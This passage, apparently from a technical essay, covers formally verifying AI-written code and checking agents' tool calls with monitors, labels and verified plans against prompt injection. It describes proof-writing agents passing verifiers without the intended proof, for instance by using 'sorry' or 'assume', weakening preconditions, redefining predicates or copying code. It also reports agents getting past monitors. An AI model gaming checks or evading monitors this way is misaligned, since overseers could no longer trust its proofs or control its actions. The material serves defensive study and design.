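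Vempaty and colleagues stress that the check for a reference to the specification is purely structural. It would reject the original Dafny version of the array maximum, because its two postconditions are written in the routine itself and don't name a predicate. It would also accept a predicate that is always true. The 1.9% is therefore not the share of meaningful proofs. Another 3.4% of the accepted HumanEval solutions had postconditions of their own. Even if all of these postconditions are good, nearly 95% of the proofs did not cover what the program returns.

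Vempaty and colleagues also built their own pipeline, in which one agent writes the specification and others write the code and the proof. It accepts a component only if a postcondition refers to the specification. They ran it on two sets of Rust problems, then ran the fully verified programs on tests the pipeline had not seen. For the simpler set, 124 of 1,080 verified programs failed (11.48%), as did 229 of 1,545 (14.82%) for the LeetCode problems in VeriContest.

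A verified program may give a wrong answer because its specification allowed it, but the fault could also be in the translation to Rust, the tests, or the way the test program calls the code. A program can also fail because it is too slow. Vempaty and colleagues did not sort the failures by cause, but they found more direct evidence of faulty specifications when they checked the preconditions and postconditions of the 1,316 VeriContest programs that had passed both Dafny and the hidden tests. Only 535 (40.7%) passed these checks too. Since the code had already passed its tests, most of the other 781 programs presumably worked but had faulty specifications.

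Specifications often leave out limits on running time. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) tested a system on competition problems with ready-made Dafny specifications, then ran the verified programs on the competitions' own tests. Of 127 verified solutions to easy and medium problems, 38 passed, 83 took too long and 6 used too much memory, but none gave a wrong answer. Part of the delay came from the way Dafny compiles to Python, and the rest came from the agents, which could choose a slow algorithm because it was easier to prove correct.

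### How an AI author can pass without proving the point

An agent that works until the verifier accepts its file may get the file accepted without writing the intended proof. Spiwack reports that his agent once duplicated his entire program to avoid proving that a reorganised version was correct. Banerjee and colleagues think that some published success rates are too high because the checks behind them missed this kind of cheating.

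The simplest way to get a claim accepted without fully proving it is to leave a step out. Lean accepts the word "sorry" in place of a proof, with a warning, and Rocq accepts "Admitted". In Dafny, "assume" takes a fact for granted, {:axiom} accepts a statement without proof, {:verify false} skips a check, and {:extern} marks code from elsewhere as trusted. Breen and colleagues reject any Dafny file that contains one of these.

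A Lean or Rocq proof may depend on a gap in an imported file, so searching only the file that contains the proof can miss it. Lean's "#print axioms" command and its Rocq equivalent, "Print Assumptions", find gaps in imported files too. A reviewer can then compare the axioms these commands report with a short list of permitted ones.

This does not reveal an added precondition, because a precondition is part of the theorem. If an agent adds the precondition that the array is in ascending order, a routine that returns the last element satisfies both original postconditions, and its proof uses no unusual axioms. The routine even returns the right answer for [5, 3, 7], which is not in order, so a test that used only that array would not expose the problem. If the preconditions contradict each other, no input satisfies them, and Dafny accepts any routine. It is therefore worth running the precondition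 on a few ordinary inputs to check that it admits them.

Comparing the statements before and after the agent's work can reveal alterations. Breen and colleagues require every precondition and postcondition in the original file to appear in the new one. They allow additional clauses because new lemmas need their own. On its own, this comparison would miss the precondition about ascending order. It would also miss an agent that leaves "ensures MaxCorrect(a, m)" in place but redefines MaxCorrect to be always true. Breen and colleagues use a second language model to look for such changes.

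A lock on the specification file is more reliable, because it does not depend on anyone's judgement. It has to cover every definition that the specification uses, as Wesselink and colleagues' tool does. But specifications are sometimes wrong, so the agent also needs a way to object. When Spiwack's agent concluded that something could not be proved, it produced counterexamples that helped him see what he had got wrong. An agent can then propose a change to the specification for a person to approve.

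If the agent is supposed to verify existing code, the code needs the same protection. Banerjee and colleagues give an example where a model was asked only for invariants but also changed the line `b := a + 1` to `b := a`. Their tool uses Dafny's parser to remove the annotations from the model's answer, then compares the rest with the original program. When the agent also writes the code, there is no original to compare with, so only the specification constrains what the code does.

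People still have to read the statements that matter. Spiwack found it very hard to notice a changed lemma among hundreds of lines of updated proof. Although he did not do so himself, he recommends keeping the important statements in a separate place, with at most trivial proofs beside them, so that any change is easy to notice.

### Testing a specification

These audits can confirm that an agent proved the statement it received, but not that the statement was right. People can partly check that by testing the specification much as they would test a program.

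One test is to run it on right and wrong outputs. The VeriContest benchmark turns each postcondition into a small program that takes an input and an output and answers yes or no. It should answer yes for every correct output and no for every incorrect one. For the input [5, 3, 7], the results would be:

| Postcondition | 7 (right) | 0 (wrong) | 5 (wrong) | 8 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The result is not negative | yes | yes | yes | yes |
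| No element exceeds the result | yes | no | no | yes |
| The result occurs in the array | yes | no | yes | no |
| Both of the last two | yes | no | no | no |

A test with only the right output would pass all four. Wrong outputs expose the gaps in a postcondition, but each exposes only certain gaps, so the choice of wrong outputs matters. If someone had tried only 0, "the result occurs in the array" would have looked sufficient. Some postconditions also cannot run as written, because a program can check a claim about every position in an array but not one about every whole number.

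Another test is to put a bug in the program on purpose and see whether the proof still passes. Suppose the loop in the array routine stops before checking the last element. The proof fails if the specification includes both postconditions. It passes if the only postcondition is "the result occurs in the array", which shows that this postcondition alone does not require the code to check the whole array.

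Neither a pass nor a failure is conclusive. The proof should still pass if the change is harmless. For example, replacing a[i] > m with a[i] >= m affects only ties and leaves the result the same. A failure may mean only that the old invariants no longer fit the new code and that another proof would succeed. Ruling this out requires proving that the damaged program violates the specification, as Google DeepMind did for the two old bugs in Signal's library.

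A check can also go in the other direction and regenerate the code from the specification. In Clover, a system from 2023, a language model sees only the specification and writes a new program that meets it. Tests then compare the new program's outputs with the original's. A model might well write a routine that always returns 0 if the specification says only "the result is not negative". The original returns 7 for [5, 3, 7], so the outputs differ, and the specification must have left something out.

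This works only if the model cannot guess the routine's purpose from other clues. A model that sees a routine called Max will probably write a correct maximum function however weak the postcondition is, so it makes sense to replace names with neutral ones first. The method can also raise false alarms. If a specification asks for the position of the largest element and that element occurs twice, two correct programs may return different positions.

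All these tests require either someone who knows the right output or a trustworthy program to start with. Expert review can find requirements that are missing from both the tests and the program. A language model can do part of this work. Breen and colleagues had a model compare each specification for their 250 competition problems with the original English text. It flagged 14 specifications for errors of meaning, which they corrected before using the benchmark. They do not report how many errors the model missed.

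### Finding bugs with and without the rule

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) gives an idea of how much a written specification helps when looking for bugs. It is about logic bugs, in which a program breaks an implicit rule for how it should work. Such a program usually does not crash, so ordinary automatic tests have nothing to detect.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* describes the study, which used 21 known bugs from four open-source projects, with most bugs in the database SQLite and the image library image-png. The model, Claude Mythos 5, received the code from before each fix and could submit up to 1,000 inputs in each of three runs. A bug counted as found if an input made the old and repaired versions behave differently. In half the trials, the model also received the rule that the code violated.

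| Method | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Code review by an agent | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with a model's help | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution directed by a model | 0 | 2 |

An informal correctness proof argues in ordinary language that the code obeys a rule. No proof assistant checks the argument, but a step that cannot be justified is a good place to look for a bug. Symbolic execution runs the program on symbols instead of numbers and uses a solver to find inputs. In those trials, the model spotted 13 of the bugs by reading the code, but the tool confirmed only two.

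When given the rule, the model found nearly all the bugs by reading and reasoning, but without it the hard part was working out what the code was supposed to do. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of specifications, because the researchers already knew about the bug when they supplied the rule. A specification written in advance contains many rules, most of which the code obeys, and it may omit the one that would expose the bug.

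Models are also getting better at working out the rules for themselves. When reviewing code without being given the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of this may be memory, since Opus 5 and later models could recall at least eight of the ten bugs made public by the end of 2024. But results also improved on the nine bugs that no model recalled, with the three models finding none, one and five respectively.

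Informal proofs also turned up new bugs, including more than 100 in the part of Linux that checks whether small programs can safely run inside its kernel. Another was that the Rust compiler accepted a program that used memory after releasing it, even though the program contained no unsafe code. This matters for tools such as Verus and Aeneas, which rely on Rust's ownership rules. In both cases the rule was unusually clear from the start, because these checks exist to reject unsafe programs.

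Category Labs, the company that develops the Monad blockchain, had a similar experience on a smaller scale. To save time, Monad executes transactions early, based on assumptions about people's balances, and repeats a transaction if an assumption is wrong. One function read a balance without recording that it depended on the exact amount, so Monad sometimes failed to repeat a transaction when it should have, and a computer on its test network crashed. Claude Opus 4.8 never found the bug, although the company gave it the code and the design document several times.

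The company then gave the model a formal specification of the function in Rocq and asked for a proof sketch. The model produced a false proof. When the company asked for a counterexample instead, in the same conversation, the model found the bug. This is one case from the company's own report, but it suggests that a formal specification can be useful before anyone proves anything. It also suggests that it is worth asking for a counterexample first, because agents sometimes spend days trying to prove a false statement that they refute at once when asked.

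### When nobody has a specification

All of this assumes that somebody can write the specification. Spiwack objects that some things, such as the parser in his SAT solver, have no clear specification, and that writing specifications requires expertise in addition to programming skill. He notes that he sells this expertise himself.

One reply is that a partial property is often enough to be useful. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing* gives the example of JSON, a common text format for data. Writing data as JSON and reading it back should return the original data:

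```
read(write(x)) = x
```

This property can be stated without describing the format, but it is weak. Two functions that return their input unchanged satisfy it without producing any JSON, so a second property should require the output to be valid JSON.

An AI system can propose properties like this one. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025), an agent inferred properties from the code and documentation of Python packages and tested them on generated inputs. Manual review found that 56% of its bug reports were valid. That rate is good for finding bugs, where a person looks at each report anyway, but it would be a poor basis for proof. Some of the other reports may come from properties that the developers never intended, and a proof doesn't show whether the property it proves is mistaken.

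Another approach is to use a simpler program as the specification. For example, a program can find the largest element of an array by sorting it and taking the last element. This is slower than going through the array once, but it is easy to understand. A proof that both programs always return the same result makes the fast one as trustworthy as the slow one. Category Labs did something similar when it proved that a C++ function in Monad matches a simpler model in Rocq. The fuzz tests that Anthropic and Theorem turned into theorems also came from existing code. However, if the same AI system writes both programs, they may reflect the same misunderstanding of the task.

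When a programmer reorganises code or makes it faster, the old version can serve as the specification, since the new one should behave the same. This avoids the question of what the program is for, but it preserves the old mistakes. Anthropic could recognise the 21 bugs in its study because it had the repaired versions to compare with. If it had treated the unrepaired versions as correct, every repair would have counted as an error.

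These replies are convincing for libraries, compilers and data formats. They help less with a whole application, where much of what people want concerns convenience or appearance. Still, some requirements that seem too vague to specify contain precise ones. Category Labs proved that every transaction Monad accepts can pay its fee when Monad executes it. The theorem would be true even if Monad accepted no transactions, and it does not cover how convenient Monad is to use.

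An internal review then found that Monad was cancelling some transactions unnecessarily. The company considers user-friendliness hard to define, but this part of it can be stated exactly: Monad should cancel a transaction only if some later transaction that it could accept might otherwise be unable to pay its fee. Proving this would have prevented the problem, but the company thought of the property only after the review.

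## Checking an agent's actions against a rule before they run

A compiler or a compression library has fixed code, so a proof about the code covers everything the program will do. An agent's next action comes from a language model, which consists of billions of learned numbers, and nobody knows how to prove what the model will request. But a separate program carries out the model's requests, so engineers can put a monitor between the two that checks each tool call against a policy and allows or blocks it. They can then prove that the monitor and policy let through only calls that obey a certain rule, whatever the model requests.

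Such a proof assumes nothing about the model, so it stays valid when a company switches to a newer one. It also holds when the model makes up a harmful action or follows instructions that an attacker has planted in an email or web page (prompt injection). AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* advises treating the model as untrusted because of these two risks.

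### How a monitor works

Suppose an agent requests a payment of 250 to a supplier. The monitor handles the request like this:

1. It intercepts the call before the call reaches the payment tool.
2. It extracts the facts that the policy refers to, such as the name of the tool, the amount and the recipient.
3. It consults its state, which is whatever it has recorded about earlier calls.
4. It evaluates the policy on these facts and the state, and allows or blocks the call.
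5. If it allows the call, it updates the state and passes the call on. If it blocks the call, it leaves the state alone and returns an error, and the agent can try something else.

Checking actions before they run works only if every call goes through the monitor and the agent cannot change the monitor, its policy or its state. In Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's platform for running agents, the monitor is therefore part of a gateway between the agents and their tools. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* argues that limits belong in the gateway rather than in each application, because every team would implement them differently.

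Some of the facts in step 2 are more trustworthy than others. In one of AWS's examples, a shop's agent requests a bulk discount, which the policy allows for platinum customers who order at least 50 items. The customer's status comes from a signed login token, which the model cannot alter, but the quantity comes from the model. The monitor can reject a quantity of 40, but it cannot check whether a quantity of 50 matches what the customer ordered.

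### What a monitor can enforce

In 2000, the computer scientist Fred Schneider showed that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if all it can do is watch a single run and stop it. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a basic limitation of its monitor.

A monitor that checks an agent's actions before they run can examine only the steps so far and the next proposed step. It may stop the run only when no continuation could obey the rule, because otherwise it would cut off an acceptable run. So it can catch every violation only if each one happens at a definite step, as with a safety property.

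Such a monitor cannot enforce a rule that every withdrawal must eventually lead to a matching deposit. Stopping the agent after the withdrawal leaves the money missing, and letting it continue does not guarantee the deposit. It sometimes helps to rewrite the rule as a limit on what the agent may do before the deposit. "No second withdrawal until the first has a matching deposit" is a safety property, and a monitor can enforce it by blocking the second withdrawal. "A deposit within ten minutes" is also a safety property, but the monitor cannot enforce it by blocking calls, because the ten minutes will pass anyway.

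Secrecy causes a different problem. Whether an agent's messages reveal a secret depends on what the agent would have sent if the secret had been different. Checking this requires comparing at least two runs, but the monitor observes only one.

### A spending limit

Suppose a company lets an agent spend at most 500 per session. The monitor's state is a single number, which starts at 0:

```
on pay(amount):
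    if total + amount <= 500
        then total := total + amount;  allow
        else block
```

If the agent requests payments of 200, 250 and 100, the first two bring the total to 450. The third would bring it to 550, so the monitor blocks it. The agent could still pay up to 50. A limit of 300 per call would allow all three payments, because each is below 300.

The proof that the total never exceeds 500 is a short induction. The total starts at 0. Suppose it is at most 500 before some call. If the monitor allows the call, the new total is total + amount, which the monitor has checked is at most 500. If it blocks the call, the total stays the same. So the total is at most 500 after any number of calls, no matter who or what chose them.

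The proof is valid, but the company can still lose more than 500. Suppose the agent requests a "payment" of −400 between two payments of 450. The total goes to 450, 50 and 500, so the monitor allows all three calls, although 900 has been paid out. The theorem only limits the variable called total, which can be lower than the amount paid out. The fix is to require amounts greater than 0 and prove that the sum of all outgoing payments never exceeds 500. Trying to prove this about the original monitor would have failed and revealed the gap.

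The other gap arises if the monitor checks a call in one step and updates the total in a later one. Suppose the agent has spent 300 and makes two calls of 200 at the same moment. Both checks may read a total of 300. Since 300 + 200 is exactly 500, both calls then pass, and the agent has spent 700. The faulty lock design failed in the same way, when two threads both read the lock as free before either set it. The induction treated the check and the update as one step, so the real monitor has to perform them as one step too.

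Which event the monitor counts also matters. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) gives the example of three simultaneous $2,000 transfers under a $5,000 limit. A policy that adds up the bank's responses allows all three because no response has arrived yet, while one that adds up the requests blocks the third. The two policies differ by one word. Counting requests is safer, but a transfer that later fails still counts toward the limit.

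### Policies about a single call

A limit of 300 per call needs no memory, and rules of this kind are much easier to analyse. AWS developed the language Cedar for them, and AgentCore's gateway uses it to decide on each call. The limit looks like this in Cedar, apart from some details:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"Pay", resource)
when { context.input.amount > 0 && context.input.amount <= 300 };
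```

The gateway blocks every call that no rule permits. A "forbid" rule overrides any number of "permit" rules, so the order of the rules doesn't matter. Cedar has no loops and keeps no state, so a decision always ends and the same request always gets the same answer. The gateway also omits from the agent's tool list any tool that the policy would always block.

Because the rules are so simple, a program can turn them into formulas, and a solver can then answer questions about all possible requests. AWS describes several mistakes that this analysis finds:

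- A rule permits refunds if the customer's status is gold and also platinum. No customer has both, so the rule permits nothing. The author should have written "or".
- A rule permits a discount if the quantity is at least 100 or less than 100, so the condition excludes nothing.
- One rule permits gold customers' refunds below $100, and another forbids gold and platinum customers' refunds below $500. The second always wins, so the first has no effect.
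- A rule permits discounts on orders of 50 or more, except for limited-edition products. Somebody narrows the exception to orders of more than 200. The rule now has an extra condition and looks stricter, but it permits more, such as a limited-edition order of 73.

The analysis can therefore compare the old and new versions of a policy before the new one takes effect. Sistla and colleagues report that the Cedar team verified its analysis in Lean and uses a Lean specification to test the program that makes the decisions. AWS says that a decision usually takes time proportional to the size of its input, but gives no figures for how much harm the policies prevent or how often they block a legitimate call.

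### Policies that remember

Cedar alone cannot express the session limit. According to AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), this matters more for agents than for ordinary software because an agent chooses the order of its actions as it runs, and a call that is safe by itself can be harmful after certain others. In ordinary software, the application's code sets the order, so access controls can check each action separately.

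In August 2026, AWS therefore released Dogwood, which extends Cedar with conditions on past events, and AgentCore now supports it. A rule can depend on whether something happened within a period of time, how often it happened, how many different values occurred, or a running total. The interpreter evaluates these conditions from a log of earlier calls and passes the result to Cedar as an additional fact. Every Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy.

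However, Cedar's solver analysis does not work on the new conditions, and decisions can become slower as the log grows. The log also has to be correct, with trustworthy times, authenticated events and no mixing of different customers' histories. InfoQ reports that the open-source interpreter is only for trying out the language. AWS plans to add rules about what must eventually happen, but Schneider's result implies that blocking calls will not be enough to enforce them.

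Tether, a research system from Google DeepMind, keeps a memory and still allows proofs about whole runs. It monitors agents that work in a computer's terminal, where the text of a command reveals little about its effects. For example, the command may start a Python script that reads any file and sends it anywhere. Tether therefore runs the command first and decides afterwards whether its effects may become real:

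1. It runs the command in a disposable layer over the file system and holds back network requests.
2. It records the system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the operating system, and translates them into 11 kinds of action, such as reading, copying or uploading a file.
3. A monitor written in Lean checks these actions against the policy and the state.
4. Tether releases a network request if the policy permits everything up to that point, and applies the changes to files if it permits the whole command. Otherwise it discards them.

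Suppose an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory over it, then tries to upload the report again. The two upload commands are identical, but Tether allows the first and blocks the second. Tether's state includes a sensitivity label for each file, and copying a file copies its label.

AWS's *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution* describes a different approach. Scripts use a small language that has no system access of its own, and a Cedar policy must authorise every operation. This avoids having to guess a command's effects, but it works only for scripts in that language.

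Tether's policy and monitor are both Lean definitions, so the proofs are about the same definitions that make the decisions. The policy in the experiments has 24 rules. A language model helped to write proofs that it guarantees seven invariants, for runs of any length:

- If a run starts without secret data in the agent's context (the text the model sees), none ever enters it.
- After the agent has seen sensitive, secret or untrusted data, it cannot gain higher privileges on the machine.
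- The agent cannot change protected system files, apart from listed exceptions.
- After it has seen sensitive, secret or untrusted data, those exceptions shrink to cache files.
- Secret data never leaves the local network, and sensitive data goes only there or to the application's own services.
- Nothing goes to a host on the blocklist.
- If the task has a list of allowed hosts, the agent cannot contact any others outside the local network and the application's services.

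The proofs start from the 11 kinds of action, so they depend on an unproved program that works out the actions from the system calls. Sistla and colleagues tested this program by having an agent try to get around the monitor. At first 40% of the attempts succeeded, partly because the program missed hard links, which give a file a second name. None succeeded after two rounds of repairs.

Sistla and colleagues then replayed recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks. Tether blocked all 344 attacks whose actions it could trace. It also blocked at least one action in 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). In 57 of these, the agent had edited a protected file without being asked or contacted an undeclared host, and they consider those blocks justified. In the other 17, a command such as a search through all files had opened a secret file. For comparison, they tested Claude Code's auto mode,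 in which a language model reviews each command. It stopped 91.6% of the same attacks and blocked at least one action in 9.7% of the harmless runs. With Tether's policy in its instructions, it stopped 89.2% of the attacks and wrongly blocked 3.5% of the harmless runs.

These figures probably overstate how well Tether works, because Sistla and colleagues had refined the policy on runs from the same benchmarks. They also left out attacks that Tether could not trace or that only someone who understood the content could recognise. Even blocking 4.7% of harmless runs would be a nuisance in practice. If one run in 1,000 contains an attack, Tether would block about 47 harmless runs for each attack. A replay also cannot show how an agent would react to a block, so nobody knows how many tasks the agents would have completed with Tether blocking actions. Tracing slowed the experiments considerably.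 Sistla and colleagues do not say by how much, but they expect faster tracing methods to help.

### Plans checked before the agent starts

An agent that is repeatedly blocked may never finish its task. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, cites one on agents that handle customer transactions. In that study, a monitor stopped 94% of the unsafe actions, but the agents found other unsafe routes. In most settings, they finished fewer than one task in 20 correctly and without a violation.

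He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, try to avoid this by giving the agent a verified plan. Suppose a customer wants to cancel a flight booking. The airline's policy requires the agent to check that the customer has not already flown part of the journey. A language model first writes a plan as a set of steps with conditions, for instance to look up the booking, work out how old it is, and cancel it if it is less than a day old. Soteria translates the plan into Dafny and adds ghost code that records every tool call. Dafny then checks three things:

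- Every call meets the tool's precondition.
- The plan cannot get stuck between steps.
- Every path through the plan obeys the policy.

This plan fails the last check because it cancels the booking without finding out whether the customer has flown. The model gets the error and revises the plan.

The agent does not have to follow the plan, and after eight failed repairs Soteria proceeds with a partly verified one. A monitor therefore also checks every call against the policy and the history of the run. If the agent tries to cancel too early, the monitor blocks the call, and the plan shows the agent what to do instead. The plan also covers some rules that a monitor cannot enforce. One benchmark requires the agent to read back every file it writes. Dafny can prove that every successful path through the plan does this, but a monitor can only detect at the end of the run that the agent skipped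 a file.

He and colleagues tested Soteria with four models on 207 live tasks: 50 for an airline, 114 for a shop, and 43 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer office and computing tasks. The agents never broke a formal rule, but this is less impressive because the monitor enforced the same rules that were used for scoring. Without the monitor, Gemini 3 Flash committed 22 violations on the airline tasks, even with verified plans.

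The success rates are more informative, although they also depend on those rules. With Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88% of the airline tasks and 90% of the shop tasks without a violation, compared with 56% and 47% with the best alternative. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini reached 60% and 35% with Soteria. Soteria's advantage with this smaller model is uncertain on the airline tasks. In a separate test with five runs and fewer planning attempts, the model averaged 51% with Soteria and 48% with a simpler monitor, and the margins of error overlapped.

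On Toolathlon, Opus 4.6 with no monitor completed 30% of the tasks, but only 12% without breaking a rule. With Soteria it completed 19%, all without breaking a rule. An organisation that does not mind the violations would get more done without Soteria, so the value of the result depends on how much each rule matters. One rule, for example, requires the agent to look at the existing files before it writes a new one.

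The monitor adds almost no delay because it only evaluates the rules on the recorded calls and needs no solver. Planning took a median of 0.4 to 2.7 seconds per conversation turn, depending on the model. It also raised the cost of an airline task with Opus 4.6 from $0.32 to $0.80. On Toolathlon, the cost fell by more than half because each task needed only one plan and the agents wasted fewer steps.

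### General rules on recorded attacks

Tether and Soteria both used rules written for the task at hand. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested how well five general rules would work. Each rule requires approval before one kind of action: deleting something, switching off a protection, making a payment, sending data out, or changing a device or its settings. They wrote the rules in a temporal logic, a language for statements about the order and timing of events, and checked recorded runs against them with an existing monitor, MonPoly.

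The recordings came from three benchmarks, and the main results concern two of them, AgentDojo and STAC. On AgentDojo, which tests prompt injection, MonPoly flagged 70.1% of the 1,931 attacks that had succeeded against GPT-4o, but also 29.3% of the harmless runs. STAC consists of 483 attacks in which a series of innocent-looking calls leads up to a harmful one, and MonPoly flagged the harmful call in 347 of them (71.8%). Two other monitors, one verified in Isabelle, flagged the same 347 attacks, so the misses came from the rules and the data rather than from bugs in MonPoly.

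The recordings rarely show whether anybody approved an action, and those from AgentDojo never do. A rule that payments need approval therefore flagged every payment, so it worked no better than a search for the word "pay" would have. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, where honest users also make many payments, the rules flagged 97.4% of the successful attacks and 79.2% of the harmless runs. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the general rules are suitable for selecting runs for human review, but not for blocking calls automatically.

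They also had to correct the program that sorted the calls into types. It treated "ack" in a tool's name as a sign of approval, even though those letters occurred in unrelated names, and it counted some read-only calls as approvals or payments. Fixing these errors raised the share of attacks caught from 61.6% to 70.1%. A verified monitor would have made the same mistakes, because it would have received the same wrong facts.

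| | Tether | Soteria | MonPoly with five general rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Recorded runs | Live tasks | Recorded runs |
| Harm blocked | 344 of 344 traceable attacks | Every call that broke a formal rule | Flagged 70.1% of attacks in AgentDojo and 71.8% in STAC |
| Tasks completed without a violation | Not measured | Airline 60–88%, shop 35–90%, Toolathlon 9–19% | Not measured |
| Harmless runs blocked | 4.7% | Not reported | 29.3% flagged |
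| Delay | Slow tracing, no figure | Median of 0.4–2.7 seconds of planning per turn | Not measured |

### Who writes the policy

Companies usually have their rules in English. In AgentCore, an administrator can write them in Cedar directly or describe them in English and let a language model translate them. AgentCore then checks that the translation refers to real tools and arguments, and a solver checks for impossible conditions and for rules that permit everything or nothing. AgentCore sends any errors back to the model for another attempt. AWS reports that this makes the translations significantly more accurate but does not say by how much.

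These checks find policies that make no sense, but they can miss a coherent policy that differs from what the administrator requested. Suppose the administrator asks for a limit of 500 per session and the model writes a limit of 500 per call. The rule passes because it refers to a real tool, and permits some payments and blocks others. A solver could expose a mistake in a single-call limit, but only if someone thought to check whether a refund above 500 can ever get through. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* extends translation to rules about sequences and totals, for which Cedar's analysis is not available.

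Dantas and colleagues consider translation the main bottleneck in the field. On one benchmark, language models translated English descriptions into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. Most of the translations followed the grammar, but only 24.8% to 34.2% kept the meaning, which shows that correct grammar doesn't guarantee correct meaning. The percentages are a poor guide to how well current models translate a spending limit, because a planning problem is much longer than a typical access rule and the survey gives most of its main findings the lowest certainty rating.

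Soteria's developers had a language model draft their rules, then reviewed the policies clause by clause. This took a few hours per benchmark and produced 98 rules in total. They still found wrong and missing rules later, when they examined the experimental results, so it is worth trying a policy on real runs even after a careful review.

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) automates more of this work. A language model drafts rules from descriptions of the tools, harmless runs and successful attacks. The Z3 solver then searches for a case that the rules would allow but a fixed security requirement forbids. If it finds one, the model revises the rules. Once no such cases remain, an administrator reviews the result. The finished policy does not need the solver when the agent runs.

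ActGov still relies on a language model while the agent runs, because its rules depend on facts such as whether an address came from the user or from an untrusted email. The model only supplies these facts, and ordinary code decides whether to allow the call. But if a planted message causes the model to record that the user supplied the address, the code may apply the rules correctly and still allow a call that it should have blocked. Z3 has checked the rules for every combination of recorded facts, but it can't check whether the facts are true.

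Sistla and colleagues also used a language model to draft and revise Tether's policy. They proved that the policy satisfies seven invariants, which are easier for reviewers to read and judge than its 24 rules with long lists of exceptions. But a policy that blocks every action would satisfy all seven, so the researchers also tested each draft on harmless tasks to see whether an agent could still do its work.

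## Tracking where an agent's data comes from

An agent may request a payment of 250 into an account because the user asked for it, or because an attacker planted the request in an invoice the agent read. The call is the same either way, so a policy that checks only the tool, the amount and the account cannot distinguish the two cases. ActGov relies on a language model to record where values came from, and an attacker may cause that model to record the wrong source. Information-flow control instead labels each piece of data when it arrives, and ordinary code passes the label on to everything computed from that data.

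### Labels and noninterference

An integrity label records whether an attacker could have influenced a value. Text the user typed is trusted, while a web page or an incoming email is untrusted. A confidentiality label records who may see a value. When a program combines several values, the result gets the strictest combination of their labels. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) also describes confidentiality labels that list the people allowed to read a value. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dave may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

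The labels are there to enforce noninterference. For integrity, this means:

```
if two runs differ only in their untrusted inputs,
then their protected actions are the same
```

Protected actions are those an attacker should not control, such as payments. In the version for secrecy, changing only the secrets changes nothing an outsider can see.

A monitor observes only one run, so it cannot compare runs with different untrusted inputs, but it can check labels instead. If the rules for passing on labels are right, a value labelled trusted would have been the same whatever the untrusted inputs were. As with interval analysis, this method can raise false alarms. For example, if x is labelled untrusted, so is x − x, even though it is always 0.

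Labels also have to cover the data a program uses to make decisions. If a program sends the word "hello" only when an account balance is above 10,000, the message reveals that the balance is above 10,000, even though its text never changes. Everything inside a conditional branch therefore needs the label of the condition.

Nobody can reliably tell which parts of a language model's input affected its answer, so the safe rule is to give the answer the strictest combination of all the labels in the input. Models also choose their words partly at random, so two runs may differ even when all their inputs are the same. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) therefore require that a change in the untrusted inputs not change the probability of any protected outcome, except through runs that never finish.

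### A report for Bob

Suppose a user tells an agent to send the quarterly report to Bob, whose address is in the project notes. The notes are untrusted because many people can edit them. The policy requires every email to have a trusted recipient.

| Step | Value | Integrity label |
|---|---|---|
| The user makes the request | "Send the report to Bob" | trusted |
| The agent opens the notes | text of the notes | untrusted |
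| A model finds the address | bob@example.com | untrusted |
| The agent requests the email | recipient: bob@example.com | untrusted, so the monitor blocks the call or asks the user |

The monitor has to intervene even if the address is genuine, because the label records only where the address came from. If an attacker changed only the notes, the report would go to a different address, which noninterference forbids.

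If the monitor asks, the user can endorse the address, which means approving it and relabeling it as trusted. Security then depends on whether the user notices a fake address such as bob@examp1e.com, which has the digit 1 in place of the letter l. A confidentiality label can limit the damage. If only the company's staff may read the report, the monitor can refuse to send it to an outside address, even one with a trusted integrity label.

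If the user types Bob's address and asks for a summary of the notes, the policy can allow the email because the recipient is trusted and only the body is untrusted. An attacker who edits the notes can still make the summary misleading, but cannot redirect the email.

### CaMeL: the plan comes first

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in 2025. It keeps untrusted text away from the model that makes the plan, and it works like this:

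1. A planning model receives the user's request and writes a program that carries it out. It has not seen any untrusted data.
2. An interpreter runs the program, calls the tools and keeps track of where each value came from.
3. If the program needs something from a piece of text, a second model reads the text and returns a value. This model cannot call tools.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the sources of the arguments against a policy, and either allows the call, blocks it or asks the user.

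For the report, the program might be:

```
notes   = read_file("project-notes.txt")
address = ask_reader("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
send_email(to=address, attachment="report.pdf")
```

An instruction hidden in the notes cannot add a line that deletes files, because the program is written before the interpreter opens the notes. The instruction can still change the address, so CaMeL also needs the check in step 4.

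Garby and colleagues estimated how much each part contributes by sorting the 144 combinations of task and attack in the banking section of AgentDojo, the prompt injection benchmark. In 97 of them, the attack needs a tool call that would not normally appear in a plan for the user's task, so writing the plan first is usually enough to stop it. Only the other 47 really test the labels. The exception was a task that asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file. The planning model sometimes wrote a program that could carry out any instruction it found there, which let an attack through when the policy checks were off.

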